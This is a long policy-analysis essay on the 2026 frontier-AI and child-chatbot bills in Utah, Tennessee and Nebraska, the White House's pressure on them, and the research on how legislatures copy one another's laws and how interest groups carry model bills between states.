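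Bos is probably right about the effect, and her argument shows that these bills do more than create paperwork. It is less clear that the effect is bad. If a company ignores its own published safeguards and a child is hurt, the family has a fair claim. The real cost is that lawyers will advise companies to promise less, a problem that Illinois's audits share. Her argument also applies mainly to the rules on chatbots and children, which the White House was more willing to leave to the states. (NetChoice also argued that forced disclosure violates free speech, which is a question for the courts.)

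### Utah's "unfixable" bill

On January 27, 2026, a House committee voted 8 to 0 to recommend an amended version of Fiefia's bill, HB 286, with two members absent or not voting (Hawkins, 2026). On February 5, the House "circled" the bill, setting it aside on the floor without a vote.

A week later, the White House sent a memo to the Utah Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. The body of the memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence. In it the administration says, without giving reasons, that it is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that goes against its AI agenda. The Utah House never returned to the bill and formally killed it on March 6, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *Utah H.B. 286* (2026).

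Fiefia blames the memo for the lack of a vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* places the memo a few days before the House circled the bill, which would fit his account. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) and PRIA both date the circling to February 5, before the memo, so the memo cannot have caused it. Axios' *Scoop* on the Utah bill cited an unnamed source who said that White House officials had urged Fiefia several times over two weeks to drop it, and that no change would satisfy them. Those talks may have begun before February 5, so private pressure might have led the House to circle the bill.

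Utah's leaders gave their own reasons for opposing HB 286. House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", and told other reporters that he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security. Cullimore said the bill departed from Utah's practice of regulating particular uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. These objections are coherent, but the public record doesn't settle whether the two men held them before anyone in Washington called or found it convenient to agree with the president.

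The bill faced obstacles even though more than nine in ten Utah voters supported each part of it in a January poll that the Deseret News obtained.

The leadership backed a different Fiefia bill, HB 438, on companion chatbots. It would have required reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human and banned content that encouraged suicide or self-harm. The House passed it 68–1, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. It failed in the Senate 12–15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Utah's legislature did not pass Fiefia's frontier rules either.

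### Tennessee's amendment

White House influence is easiest to prove in Tennessee, because a bill's sponsor described it in public. On March 24, Senator Ken Yager presented SB 2171 to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a bill on both frontier models and chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. On April 7, he told another committee that the White House had called that morning and that he was deleting parts of the bill at its suggestion. Axios' *Scoop* on Tennessee and Nebraska quotes him as saying that the bill no longer covered companies simply for being frontier developers and applied to "only chatbots".

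MultiState also reports that the amendment removed the frontier rules. But a week later, StateScoop still described a bill with a $500 million threshold for frontier developers and a narrower definition of catastrophic risk. StateScoop may have been describing another version, or the amendment may have left some frontier language in place. Yager's statement establishes that the White House asked for cuts and that he accepted them, but it doesn't show exactly what remained.

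The House voted 94–0 on April 16, but it adopted three amendments that day, according to LegiScan, so its members may not have been voting for the original frontier duties. The unanimous committee votes in March are better evidence of Republican support for those duties, because they came before the April 7 call.

Even with the White House's changes accepted, the bill died in committee after the Senate returned it there on April 15. No published account ties the White House to the Senate's decision. Tennessee did enact a ban on advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to the law firm Orrick. SB 1700, a separate chatbot bill that passed in May, had been reduced to a study of possible regulation, according to the State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026).

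### Nebraska's two chatbot bills

Senator Tanya Storer presented LB 1083 to a Nebraska committee on February 9 as a "light approach" that applied only to the largest companies. She said it complied with Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws because the order let states protect minors. The state attorney general's office supported the bill and nobody testified against it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*.

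The committee nevertheless replaced the whole text. Its amendment, the Nebraska Legislature's *AM2618* (2026), carries the date March 11 and contains a chatbot bill by another senator, Dave Murman. The committee then advanced LB 1083 by 7–0. Axios describes the change as narrowing the bill to chatbots, which is true of its subject. But on chatbots the new text was far stricter than Storer's:

- Companies whose chatbots had human-like features would owe users a fiduciary duty, which means putting users' interests ahead of their own profit.
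- Companies would have to verify ages and keep minors away from human-like features altogether.
- Users and parents could sue for $100 to $10,000 per incident, or for their actual losses if those were greater.

Axios also reports that White House officials pressed Nebraska legislators for changes, but it doesn't say when. No public document shows that the White House asked for this amendment, and it would be odd for it to request a fiduciary duty enforced by private lawsuits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed LB 1083 in a letter dated March 18, a week after the date on the amendment, though the letter still used the bill's original title (CCIA, 2026). LB 1083 died on April 17, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

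Nebraska's new chatbot law came from a third text, Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Legislators added it to LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data. LB 525 passed 49–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026), and the governor signed it on April 14.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) regulates chatbots and places no duties on frontier developers as such. From July 2027, companies must tell minors that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. They must also have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and a company's penalties cannot exceed $500,000. The law exempts voice assistants, customer service tools and chatbots that are features of other kinds of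 software.

Google, the industry association Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber had testified for LB 1185, according to the Nebraska Legislature. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar exemptions in bills in several other states, and noted that the exemption for chatbots inside other services could free companies such as Google and Meta from the rules. In August, *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation* (Wham, 2026) promoted the law on a website run by CCIA, which had opposed LB 1083.

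### Why child protection got further

In each of the three states, the chatbot rules outlasted those on catastrophic risk, though only Nebraska enacted a general chatbot law. Several explanations fit, but no legislator's statement proves that any one of them was decisive.

The executive order's exemption for child safety gave Republicans a way to act without defying the president, though it didn't guarantee that the White House would accept their bills. Bos argued that the White House's later recommendations to Congress left room only for general laws that protect children, such as bans on sexual exploitation, and not for Tennessee's chatbot-specific rules. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in February the White House contacted the Speaker of Florida's House about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which included protections for minors. A White House official told NPR that the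 White House had never told a state it could not protect children.

Chatbot rules also fit the distinction that Utah's leaders drew between using AI and developing it. A legislature can regulate how a company's chatbot interacts with children in its state without claiming authority over how the company trains its models. Frontier rules are harder to describe as rules about use, even when they require only disclosure, because developers must disclose how they build and test their models.

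Industry support probably mattered as much in Nebraska. Legislators there had a choice between a strict chatbot bill and a mild one, and they enacted the one Google backed. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write such laws to exempt some of their main products. Appeals to child protection were not enough to pass every bill. Murman's version had the support of religious and family groups but died along with Storer's.

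### Republican legislators and a Republican White House

None of this suggests that Republicans in these states disliked transparency rules. Their committees approved all three original bills, or amended versions, without a dissenting vote. The three governors were also among 17 Republican governors who opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska's Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium* and the Nebraska Examiner.

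Axios found that Republican legislators who favored guardrails did not want to cross a White House held by their own party, though one complained about "unelected bureaucrats". Yager had reason to take the White House's call and to want its approval. A call to Governor Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, would have carried much less weight.

The threat of losing federal money may have added to the pressure. In Missouri, two Republican senators stalled an AI liability bill by their colleague Joe Nicola, saying the state might lose federal broadband funds. Mitchell puts the sum at almost $90 million and MultiState at $900 million. Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, who told him that the bill was too broad and its penalties "a bit steep". The Los Angeles Times reported that by June the administration had given no sign of withholding money from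 any state or suing one over an AI law.

Party control is therefore an obstacle to frontier laws, but it seems to work more through ties to this White House than through Republican opinion about AI. It can't explain everything, since Utah's Senate rejected a chatbot bill that its own leaders supported, and Tennessee's bill failed after its sponsor had given the White House what it asked for. Either state's frontier rules might have failed even without White House intervention. Storer has proposed a legislative study of what Nebraska should do about AI's risks to public safety, and LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* lists the proposal as still in committee.

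## Why legislatures copy each other's laws: what research has measured

Legislators in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska worked from California's frontier AI law, though their states have little in common with California politically. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. They have studied it since the 1960s. Much of their work tries to distinguish copying from coincidence, because two states with the same problem and the same party in power may pass similar laws without either influencing the other.

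### The yearly chance of adoption

The political scientist Jack Walker shaped later research with *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969). He recorded when each state adopted each of 88 programs and gave higher scores to states that acted early. New York, Massachusetts and California scored highest. Large, wealthy states generally led, while others followed a leader in their own region. Walker thought legislators didn't have time to study every problem, so they looked at what a state they respected had done. In one of his examples, several states copied a California law on retail prices so closely that they reproduced its typographical errors.

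A ranking identifies leaders, but it can't explain why a particular state acts in a particular year. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry addressed this in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990) with event history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. Their data had one entry for each state in each year until the state adopted a lottery, when it dropped out. The hazard is the share of the remaining states that adopt in a given year. With invented numbers:

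| Year | States still without the policy | States that adopt | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 2 | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| 3 | 45 | 9 | 20% |

Diffusion would make the hazard rise, but so could a national scandal in year 3. To help tell them apart, the researcher compares states that border an earlier adopter with states that don't. Suppose 15 of the 45 states in year 3 border an earlier adopter and 6 of them adopt, a hazard of 40%. Of the other 30, only 3 adopt, a hazard of 10%. A regression makes this kind of comparison across all years while holding constant other factors such as wealth and party control.

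Berry and Berry found that states were more likely to start a lottery if their neighbors had one, if their finances were poor and if it was an election year. Legislators may have copied neighboring states because they saw a lottery work there, or because they wanted to stop residents from crossing the border to buy tickets.

*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) followed 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. Its data contain nearly 400 adopted bills and more than 5,700 state-years, a hazard (the yearly chance that a state without a policy adopts it) of roughly 7%. That is probably high for policies in general, because researchers mostly study policies that did spread. For the frontier laws, the hazard was 4% in 2025 (California and New York, out of 50 states) and is 2% so far in 2026 (Illinois, out of the remaining 48). Three adoptions are far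 too few for a regression, and Illinois borders neither of the other two states. Evidence about why these laws spread has to come from their texts and the record of how they passed.

### Four mechanisms

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four reasons why one government might follow another, each of which should leave different evidence in the record.

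- Learning: officials adopt a policy because they have seen it work elsewhere. They should wait for results, cite them, and correct the earlier version's faults.
- Economic competition: officials respond to what a neighbor's policy does to their own economy, as with lottery tickets. They should talk about businesses or customers moving, and the effect should be strongest between places that compete.
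- Imitation: officials copy a leader in order to resemble it, whatever the policy achieves. They should act quickly, before results are in, and keep details that make little sense at home.
- Coercion: a more powerful government pushes a weaker one toward a policy or away from it. The record should contain mandates, conditions on funding, threats or preemption.

Shipan and Volden studied anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence that policies spread in four ways: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition, imitation of larger cities, and coercion by state governments. The effect of imitation faded soonest. Big cities imitated less than small ones and were better at learning from others. State governments could also stop local rules from spreading by preempting them.

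Learning, competition and imitation are hard to observe. Hansen and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers measure them inconsistently and that the measures often overlap. For example, researchers can use a neighboring state's earlier adoption of a law as a measure of any of the three. Studying the wording of bills avoids some of this problem because it at least shows which text a legislature used.

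### How to measure copied text

The simplest common measure is cosine similarity, which compares how often two texts use each word:

similarity = Σ(Aᵢ × Bᵢ) ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in the first and second text. Suppose one bill uses "developer", "report" and "incident" 2, 1 and 1 times, and another uses them 1, 1 and 2 times. The top of the fraction is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the bottom is √6 × √6 = 6, and the similarity is 0.83. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

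Cosine similarity ignores word order, so a bill that makes developers report to the state and one that makes the state report to developers could score as identical. It also rates any two bills on the same subject as somewhat similar, since both use the subject's vocabulary.

Shared word sequences are better evidence of copying. A strict test counts two bills as related only if they share several runs of, say, ten identical words, but one changed word breaks a run. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used a less strict method called local alignment, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. The computer lines up two passages, adds points for each matching word and subtracts points for each mismatch or gap. It then keeps the stretch with the highest total.

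Their example comes from bills in Alaska and North Carolina on a balanced budget agreement. Both passages contain "is amended by adding", then a reference to new text, then "compact for a balanced budget". North Carolina's has an extra "a", "article" where Alaska's has "sections", and the article number 80 where Alaska's has 6. If each match adds 2 points and each mismatch or gap subtracts 1 (the researcher chooses these values), the longest exact run, which has five words, scores 10. The full alignment has 13 matches, two mismatches and one gap, so it scores 26 − 3 = 23.

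But eight of those 13 matching words belong to the formula that drafters use to insert any new article into any code. Standard legal wording like this, called boilerplate, is similar in thousands of unrelated bills. To give common wording less weight, Linder and colleagues compare each alignment with 1,000 others chosen at random and multiply its score by one minus the average similarity. A score of 100 falls to 40 if the average similarity is 0.6, but only to 90 if it is 0.1.

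Researchers applied text alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Of some 225 million alignments, only about 43,000 scored above 1,000, so heavy copying is rare among the pairs of bills that might share text. To check the scores, the researchers tested whether they could recover the subject groups that the National Conference of State Legislatures had assigned to a set of bills. Alignment scored 0.17 on this test and cosine similarity 0.15, where guessing would score 0.06 and a perfect result 1. Very high alignment scores were reliable, but the method missed most of the pairs that belonged together.

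Neither measure detects the same idea expressed in different words. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) compared local alignment with a trained language model on 1,091 pairs of sections from health care bills, and alignment misclassified many of them. A high score is good evidence of copying, but a low score doesn't rule it out, because a lobbyist could persuade a second state to adopt the same policy and that state's drafters could write it from scratch.

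### Who copies, and what it costs

Hansen and colleagues used cosine similarity to find out which legislatures copy most. They scored each state's new law from 0 to 100 against every earlier state's law on the same subject and kept the highest score. Indiana's 2000 law on safely giving up unwanted newborns scored 71 against Texas's 1999 law. Indiana kept much of the wording but changed the age limit and added a rule to protect the identity of whoever left the child.

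The study's main finding is that legislatures with fewer resources copy more. Its model predicts that a bill in New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature by the study's main measure, will score about 21 points higher than one in California, which has the most professional. The predicted gap is 14 points with a second measure of professionalism. Staff budgets seemed to matter more than session length or legislators' pay, but that result did not hold under weaker statistical assumptions. Copying also increased as a policy spread, which fits the idea that states settle on a common version after experimenting.

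*Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) found that, across 18 policies, legislatures rewrote complex laws more than simple ones, and those with few resources rewrote complex laws about as much as the others did. Judging by staff size alone, the well-staffed legislatures of New York and Illinois should have rewritten California's frontier AI law, and states with small staffs should have copied it. But frontier AI is a technical subject, so staff size may make less difference.

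Copying has drawbacks. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill in 2014 because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from a model bill. Joshua Jansa told Route Fifty (2022) that he had compared results for laws on vaping, school bullying and organ donation and found "about a 12% reduction in success" where states copied more. He added that a copied law still delivers most of the benefit. Without copying, a small state may never pass a law at all.

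### Bills that interest groups write

Legislators also copy from outside groups. The standard example is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization founded in 1973 that brings state legislators together with companies. Hertel-Fernandez describes how it works in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014). Legislators pay $50 a year to belong, and companies pay $7,000 to $25,000. Task forces of legislators and company representatives draft model bills, and the corporate members can block drafts they dislike. ALEC then supplies the finished text along with research, talking points and expert witnesses, so a legislator needs to do little more than introduce it.

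He argued that this appeals most to legislators who lack staff and time and already sympathize with business. To test this, he used a leaked ALEC scorecard from 1995, which listed 231 of its bills as enacted by the states. The median state had enacted three. His model predicts that a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy would enact 14 ALEC bills, compared with about two where legislators spent the most.

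The pattern also held for individual legislators in ten states. ALEC models made up about 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators who led no committee, and 7% for those with three or more leadership posts. Even among non-Republican legislators, about 36% had sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

These correlations come from a single year. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports a different result from Mary Kroeger, who found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. The two results may be compatible, because Hertel-Fernandez measured ALEC's share of each legislator's bills. A senior legislator who introduces many bills could include several from ALEC and still have a low share. Even so, inexperienced legislators may not be the only ones who accept a prepared text.

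Jansa and Garrett studied two issues on which interest groups had promoted model bills: limits on insurance coverage for abortion and "stand your ground" self-defense laws. They linked each state's law to the earlier text it most resembled. On both issues, the interest group was at the center of the network, rather than any state. Oklahoma's self-defense law had a similarity score of 0.948 with ALEC's model, and Hansen and colleagues later scored its similarity to Florida's law at 0.88. ALEC had taken up the idea after Florida passed its law. Because a group can turn one state's law into a model and spread it to others, it is difficult to say whether Oklahoma copied Florida or ALEC.

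The best-known count comes from "Copy, Paste, Legislate", a 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity that checked nearly a million bills against model legislation. It found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The Center also built a public search tool, which The Living Library's *Copy, Paste, Legislate* describes as a way to find out whether elected lawmakers wrote a bill themselves. ALEC's models account for nearly 2,900 bills in all 50 states, according to the Harvard Political Review.

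Those ten thousand bills were only about 1% of the bills that the journalists checked. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin found a similar proportion over a longer period in their academic study, *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*. They traced 10,370 bills introduced between 1995 and 2013, or about 0.8% of the total, to one business group's proposals. The same proposals produced 1,573 laws, about 0.7% of those enacted, so the group's bills were no more likely to pass than other bills.

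*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compares more than 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies with more than 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to write their own text or borrow another state's than to use a model, which also casts doubt on the idea that interest groups write most state law. Jansa and Garrett reached the opposite result partly because they chose issues on which a group was known to have a model. These findings suggest that model bills are a small part of state lawmaking but can dominate an issue once an organized group promotes one.

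### Strict rules that spread through the market

A state's rule can also spread without any other legislature voting for it. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers that had to meet California's limits to sell there had a reason to build cleaner cars for other markets too. They could also gain if other governments adopted the strict limits, because their rivals would then bear the same cost.

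Anu Bradford gave the idea a European form in an article of 2012 and a later book, *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She distinguishes companies' voluntary use of one government's rule everywhere from the adoption of that rule by other governments. The voluntary kind depends on five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- Its government has the expertise and power to enforce the rule.
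- That government is willing to set a strict rule.
- Companies can't escape the rule by moving, because it applies to sales in the market.
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to run separate versions.

The last condition often determines whether a company follows the strictest rule everywhere. A manufacturer that makes one chemical formula for the whole world will do so, but a website operator can treat visitors differently depending on where they live.

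This condition holds only weakly in privacy law, and companies responded to California's 2018 Consumer Privacy Act in different ways. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the act's main rights to customers across the country, as the theory predicts. Many other companies gave the new rights only to Californians, often through a link marked as not applying to anyone else.

Other legislatures then mostly copied Virginia's 2021 privacy act, which was easier on companies than California's law. Well over a dozen states followed its general design. Virginia leaves enforcement to its attorney general, whereas California has a dedicated privacy agency and lets people sue over some data breaches. Virginia's law isn't weaker in every respect, since it requires companies to get consent before they use sensitive data. Lehane took the spread of these matching laws as his precedent for reverse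 federalism.

The size of California's market did not make its privacy statute the national model. Companies that could separate Californians from other customers had no reason to want California's rule elsewhere, and they had a milder text to offer legislators. Frontier AI is different because a developer trains one model for the whole country. The industry's preferences also differed, because California's privacy law was the strict option, while its frontier AI law was the lighter of the two texts on offer in late 2025, when the alternative was New York's original RAISE Act.

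### Studies of state AI bills

Research on AI bills is recent, and most of it asks which states act rather than which states copy. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a Brookings study, analyzed 385 bills. They looked for combinations of traits that go with many AI bills or few, and found two paths to high activity:

- a younger population and voters who lean Democratic;
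- high income per person and a Democratic governor.

Of the five Democratic states where legislators introduced frontier bills, California, New York and Illinois fit both descriptions, and Massachusetts and Connecticut fit the one about income. Low activity was associated with Republican-leaning voters, with an older and poorer population (as in Michigan), or with an older population and a Republican governor.

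The result fits Walker's picture of wealthy states as leaders. But if rich Democratic states tend to regulate AI anyway, three of them could pass frontier laws at about the same time without influencing one another. The study did not examine the bills' wording, so it can't show whether states copied each other or acted independently. The article also describes the 385 bills inconsistently, both as those introduced from January 2023 to October 2025 and as those of the 2025 session, and MultiState counted far more for 2025 alone.

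In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), the same researchers examined which bills pass. By October 20, 2025, 44 of 114 bills on responsible governance had become law, a much higher rate than for bills on transparency and trust. Wealthier states had more failed bills. Bills also tended not to pass in high-income states with Democratic-leaning voters, a pattern the researchers tentatively attribute to resistance from powerful technology companies. They counted bills still pending on October 20 as not passed. New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision that day.

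Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) found that by late June 2025, New York had introduced the most AI legislation that year, but Texas had passed the most.

ALEC has also written a model bill on AI, the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, which it finished in August 2024. The act would let companies apply for temporary relief from state rules while they test products. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says several states' efforts show the act's influence, but it doesn't compare the texts. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) measures how closely AI bills resemble two other models, one from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, and one from Workday, a company that sells software for managing employees. Neither model seems to have spread widely among the states. A handful of bills each year from 2023 to 2025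 resembled the Lawyers' Committee's text, and the number that resembled Workday's fell sharply in 2025.

The clearest evidence of copying in AI policy concerns schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,539 pages of guidance from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico. Of these documents, 78% cited TeachAI, a nonprofit, and some reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. When departments cited other states, they mostly chose a few that had acted early, such as Oregon and Washington. The documents' emphasis was unrelated to a state's party politics, population or resources.

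That last finding contrasts with the Brookings study, where party and income mattered a great deal. The likely reason is that school guidance is nonbinding advice from officials, so it gives companies and party leaders little to fight over. Frontier bills create legal duties and fines, and they have to pass a vote. A ready-made text may be enough to spread school guidance but not frontier bills.

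### What each explanation predicts for frontier bills

The table applies these explanations to the frontier bills. It includes the possibility that no diffusion took place.

| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Legislators cite results from California and repair faults in its law | States act before California's law has produced results |
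| Economic competition | Legislators worry about AI companies moving, or about being the only state with a rule | Companies' location hardly features in the debates |
| Imitation | Fast, close copies that keep features peculiar to California | Later states change the substance |
| Coercion | Bills change or stop after federal threats | Bills fail at the same rate without pressure |
| Interest groups | The same organizations supply drafts and witnesses in several states | Legislative staff work directly from California's text |
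| Market route | Developers follow California's rule nationwide and support copies elsewhere | Developers already bound by the rule fight the copies |
| Shared traits, without diffusion | Similar states write different texts at about the same time | Unusual phrases and provisions match |

Imitation, interest groups and the market route can all produce a near-verbatim copy, so even a very high similarity score would not distinguish between them. They differ in who brings the law to another state. In pure imitation, a legislator or governor takes up the leading state's law unprompted. The interest-group explanation requires an organization that works in several state capitals. The market route changes statutes only if companies lobby for a rule they already follow.

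More than one explanation can apply to the same bill. Oklahoma's self-defense law had both another state's example and an organization promoting it, and a frontier AI bill could have a company's support as well. Researchers can use testimony, endorsements, lobbying records and sponsors' accounts of where they got their text to tell these explanations apart.

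## Who carried the frontier bills from state to state

Shared wording can show that two bills are related, but identifying who carried the text between states requires lobbying records, testimony and sponsors' accounts. For the frontier bills, some of this evidence is limited.

### Four texts side by side

The table compares California's law with the bills in Massachusetts, Nebraska and Utah as they stood when their frontier provisions first appeared.

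| Clause | California SB 53 | Massachusetts S 2630 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | Identical | Same words, plus an exemption for universities | "a person who has used, or initiated the use of," enough computing power; exempts universities |
| Catastrophic risk: weapons | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a weapon | Identical | Identical | "assistance in creating or releasing" a weapon |
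| Duty to publish | A "frontier AI framework" on ten matters | Identical | A "public safety and child protection plan" on the same ten, rearranged, plus child safety | A "public safety plan" on the same ten, in the same order |
| Theft of model weights | An incident only if it causes death or injury | Identical | Always an incident | Always an incident |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | Attorney general | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
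| Child safety duties | None | None | New | New |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute | MassCompute | None | None |

Massachusetts made the closest copy. Apart from a trust fund and some changes of names and officials, the Massachusetts Legislature's S 2630 repeats long stretches of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the enacted law. It calls its parts "subdivisions", as California statutes do. When Senator Rush amended a later version of the chapter in July 2026, he wrote "subsection" instead, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The lettering in S 2630 also restarts at (a) partway through its second section, exactly where California's law begins a new section, so whoever copied the text seems to have dropped a heading.

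Massachusetts had started with a different bill. Senator Barry Finegold's original would have required a kill switch for the highest-risk models, according to the Legislature's summary. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement, so Massachusetts may have followed California twice.

Nebraska's drafters adapted more. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) divides the ten matters between duties for frontier developers and duties they share with chatbot companies. But it keeps California's remark that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The remark imposes no duty, and two states are unlikely to have written it independently.

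Utah's bill is the most heavily reworded. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) moves the figures for deaths and damage into a new term, "catastrophic loss". It also drops the word "expert-level", which slightly widens the definition of catastrophic risk. It would still count as copied under a strict test that looks for runs of ten identical words. Its sentence creating the duty to publish shares 15 consecutive words with California's, and Nebraska's shares 12. All four texts define a model weight in the same 22 words.

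### A second template

Nebraska's and Utah's bills also share wording that California's law lacks:

- Both treat unauthorized access to model weights, or their "inadvertent release", as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.
- Both count a loss of control that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, again without requiring an injury.
- Both define a covered chatbot as one that holds humanlike conversations, that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users.
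- Both define a child safety risk by asking whether a person who behaved as the chatbot did would be acting intentionally or recklessly.

The first two provisions close a gap in California's law that New York had copied. Tennessee's bill belongs to the same group. Its definition of child safety risk, as given in LegiList's *HB 1898*, closely follows Utah's, including the reference to a frontier developer's foundation model.

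The whistleblower section of Utah's bill also refers twice to "Part 1, Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection", but Part 1 of the bill has a different title. The wrong title closely matches the name of the Tennessee bill and one of the Illinois bills, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Utah's drafters were probably adapting a document with that name and did not update the two references.

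The dates make a common draft more likely than a chain of copying. Nebraska's bill appeared on January 15, 2026, Utah's text is dated January 19, and Tennessee's House bill followed on January 22, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1898* (2026). Copying would have required a legislator to find another state's bill, adapt it to local law and file it within days.

Whoever wrote the draft was also following New York's legislation. Utah's maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones match those in the rewritten RAISE Act, which New York lawmakers had introduced on January 6. Both the Utah and Nebraska bills require companies to describe their plans "in detail", another of New York's additions.

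### The two groups behind California's law

Legislative analyses in California name a bill's "source", meaning whoever proposed it or asked the author to take it up. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. Encode and the Secure AI Project then advocated for the bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Secure AI Project also helped shape Illinois's SB 315.

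Sneha Revanur founded Encode, also called Encode AI, in 2020. Nick Beckstead leads the Secure AI Project and previously spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which distributes money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The most detailed account of their work in Republican states is the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The Examiner is a conservative outlet, and its headline shows what it thought the story was. It had also published Justin Haskins's defense of Utah's bill the month before, however, so it wasn't simply campaigning against the legislation. Its findings, which it attributes to public records, differ by state:

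- In Nebraska, both groups hired lobbyists in early January 2026, within days of each other, and used the same firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady. Together they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March, not counting staff time.
- In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of the bill's sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia. Both groups registered lobbyists in the months before he introduced the bill.
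- In Tennessee, both groups registered lobbyists before the bill appeared and seem to have shared a firm. They also ran a public campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

The Washington Examiner's earlier article *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* adds detail on Utah. Encode made its donation on January 14. The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, and its analyst Andrew Doris had registered as a lobbyist in October 2025.

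The spending figure comes from the Examiner alone. It is considerable by state standards, as the article notes, but the American Innovators Network spent more than six times as much against AI regulation in New York in 2025. The shared lobbying firm is weaker evidence of coordination than it sounds, because two newcomers with the same goal could easily have chosen the same established firm. Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady was already in the state's lobbying register the previous April (Nebraska Legislature, 2025). But the groups had worked together on SB 53, so there is little reason to doubt that they coordinated. That earlier work is better evidence of coordination than anything in the two Examiner articles, neither of which mentions it.

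Encode and the Secure AI Project also commissioned the January poll in which more than nine in ten Utah voters supported every part of HB 286. According to Deseret News (2026), the firm Public Opinion Strategies conducted it and found that 61% opposed Trump's order against state AI laws. Encode then cited the results in mass texts urging voters to press their representatives, and blamed "an unelected White House bureaucrat" for trying to stifle the will of Utahns. Voters probably do favor asking AI companies for safety plans, but advocates paid for this poll, and most respondents had presumably never heard of the bill. The poll also doesn't measure how many would have cared if the bill failed.

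### The groups' reply

Both organizations call their work bipartisan. The Secure AI Project told the Examiner that public support for safeguards "likely underpins much of the inbound interest we have from elected officials". By the group's account, legislators who already wanted a bill came to it for help.

That is plausible for Fiefia. He had worked at Google, passed an online privacy law in his first term and co-chaired a national task force on state AI policy, so he didn't need a lobbyist to interest him in technology companies.

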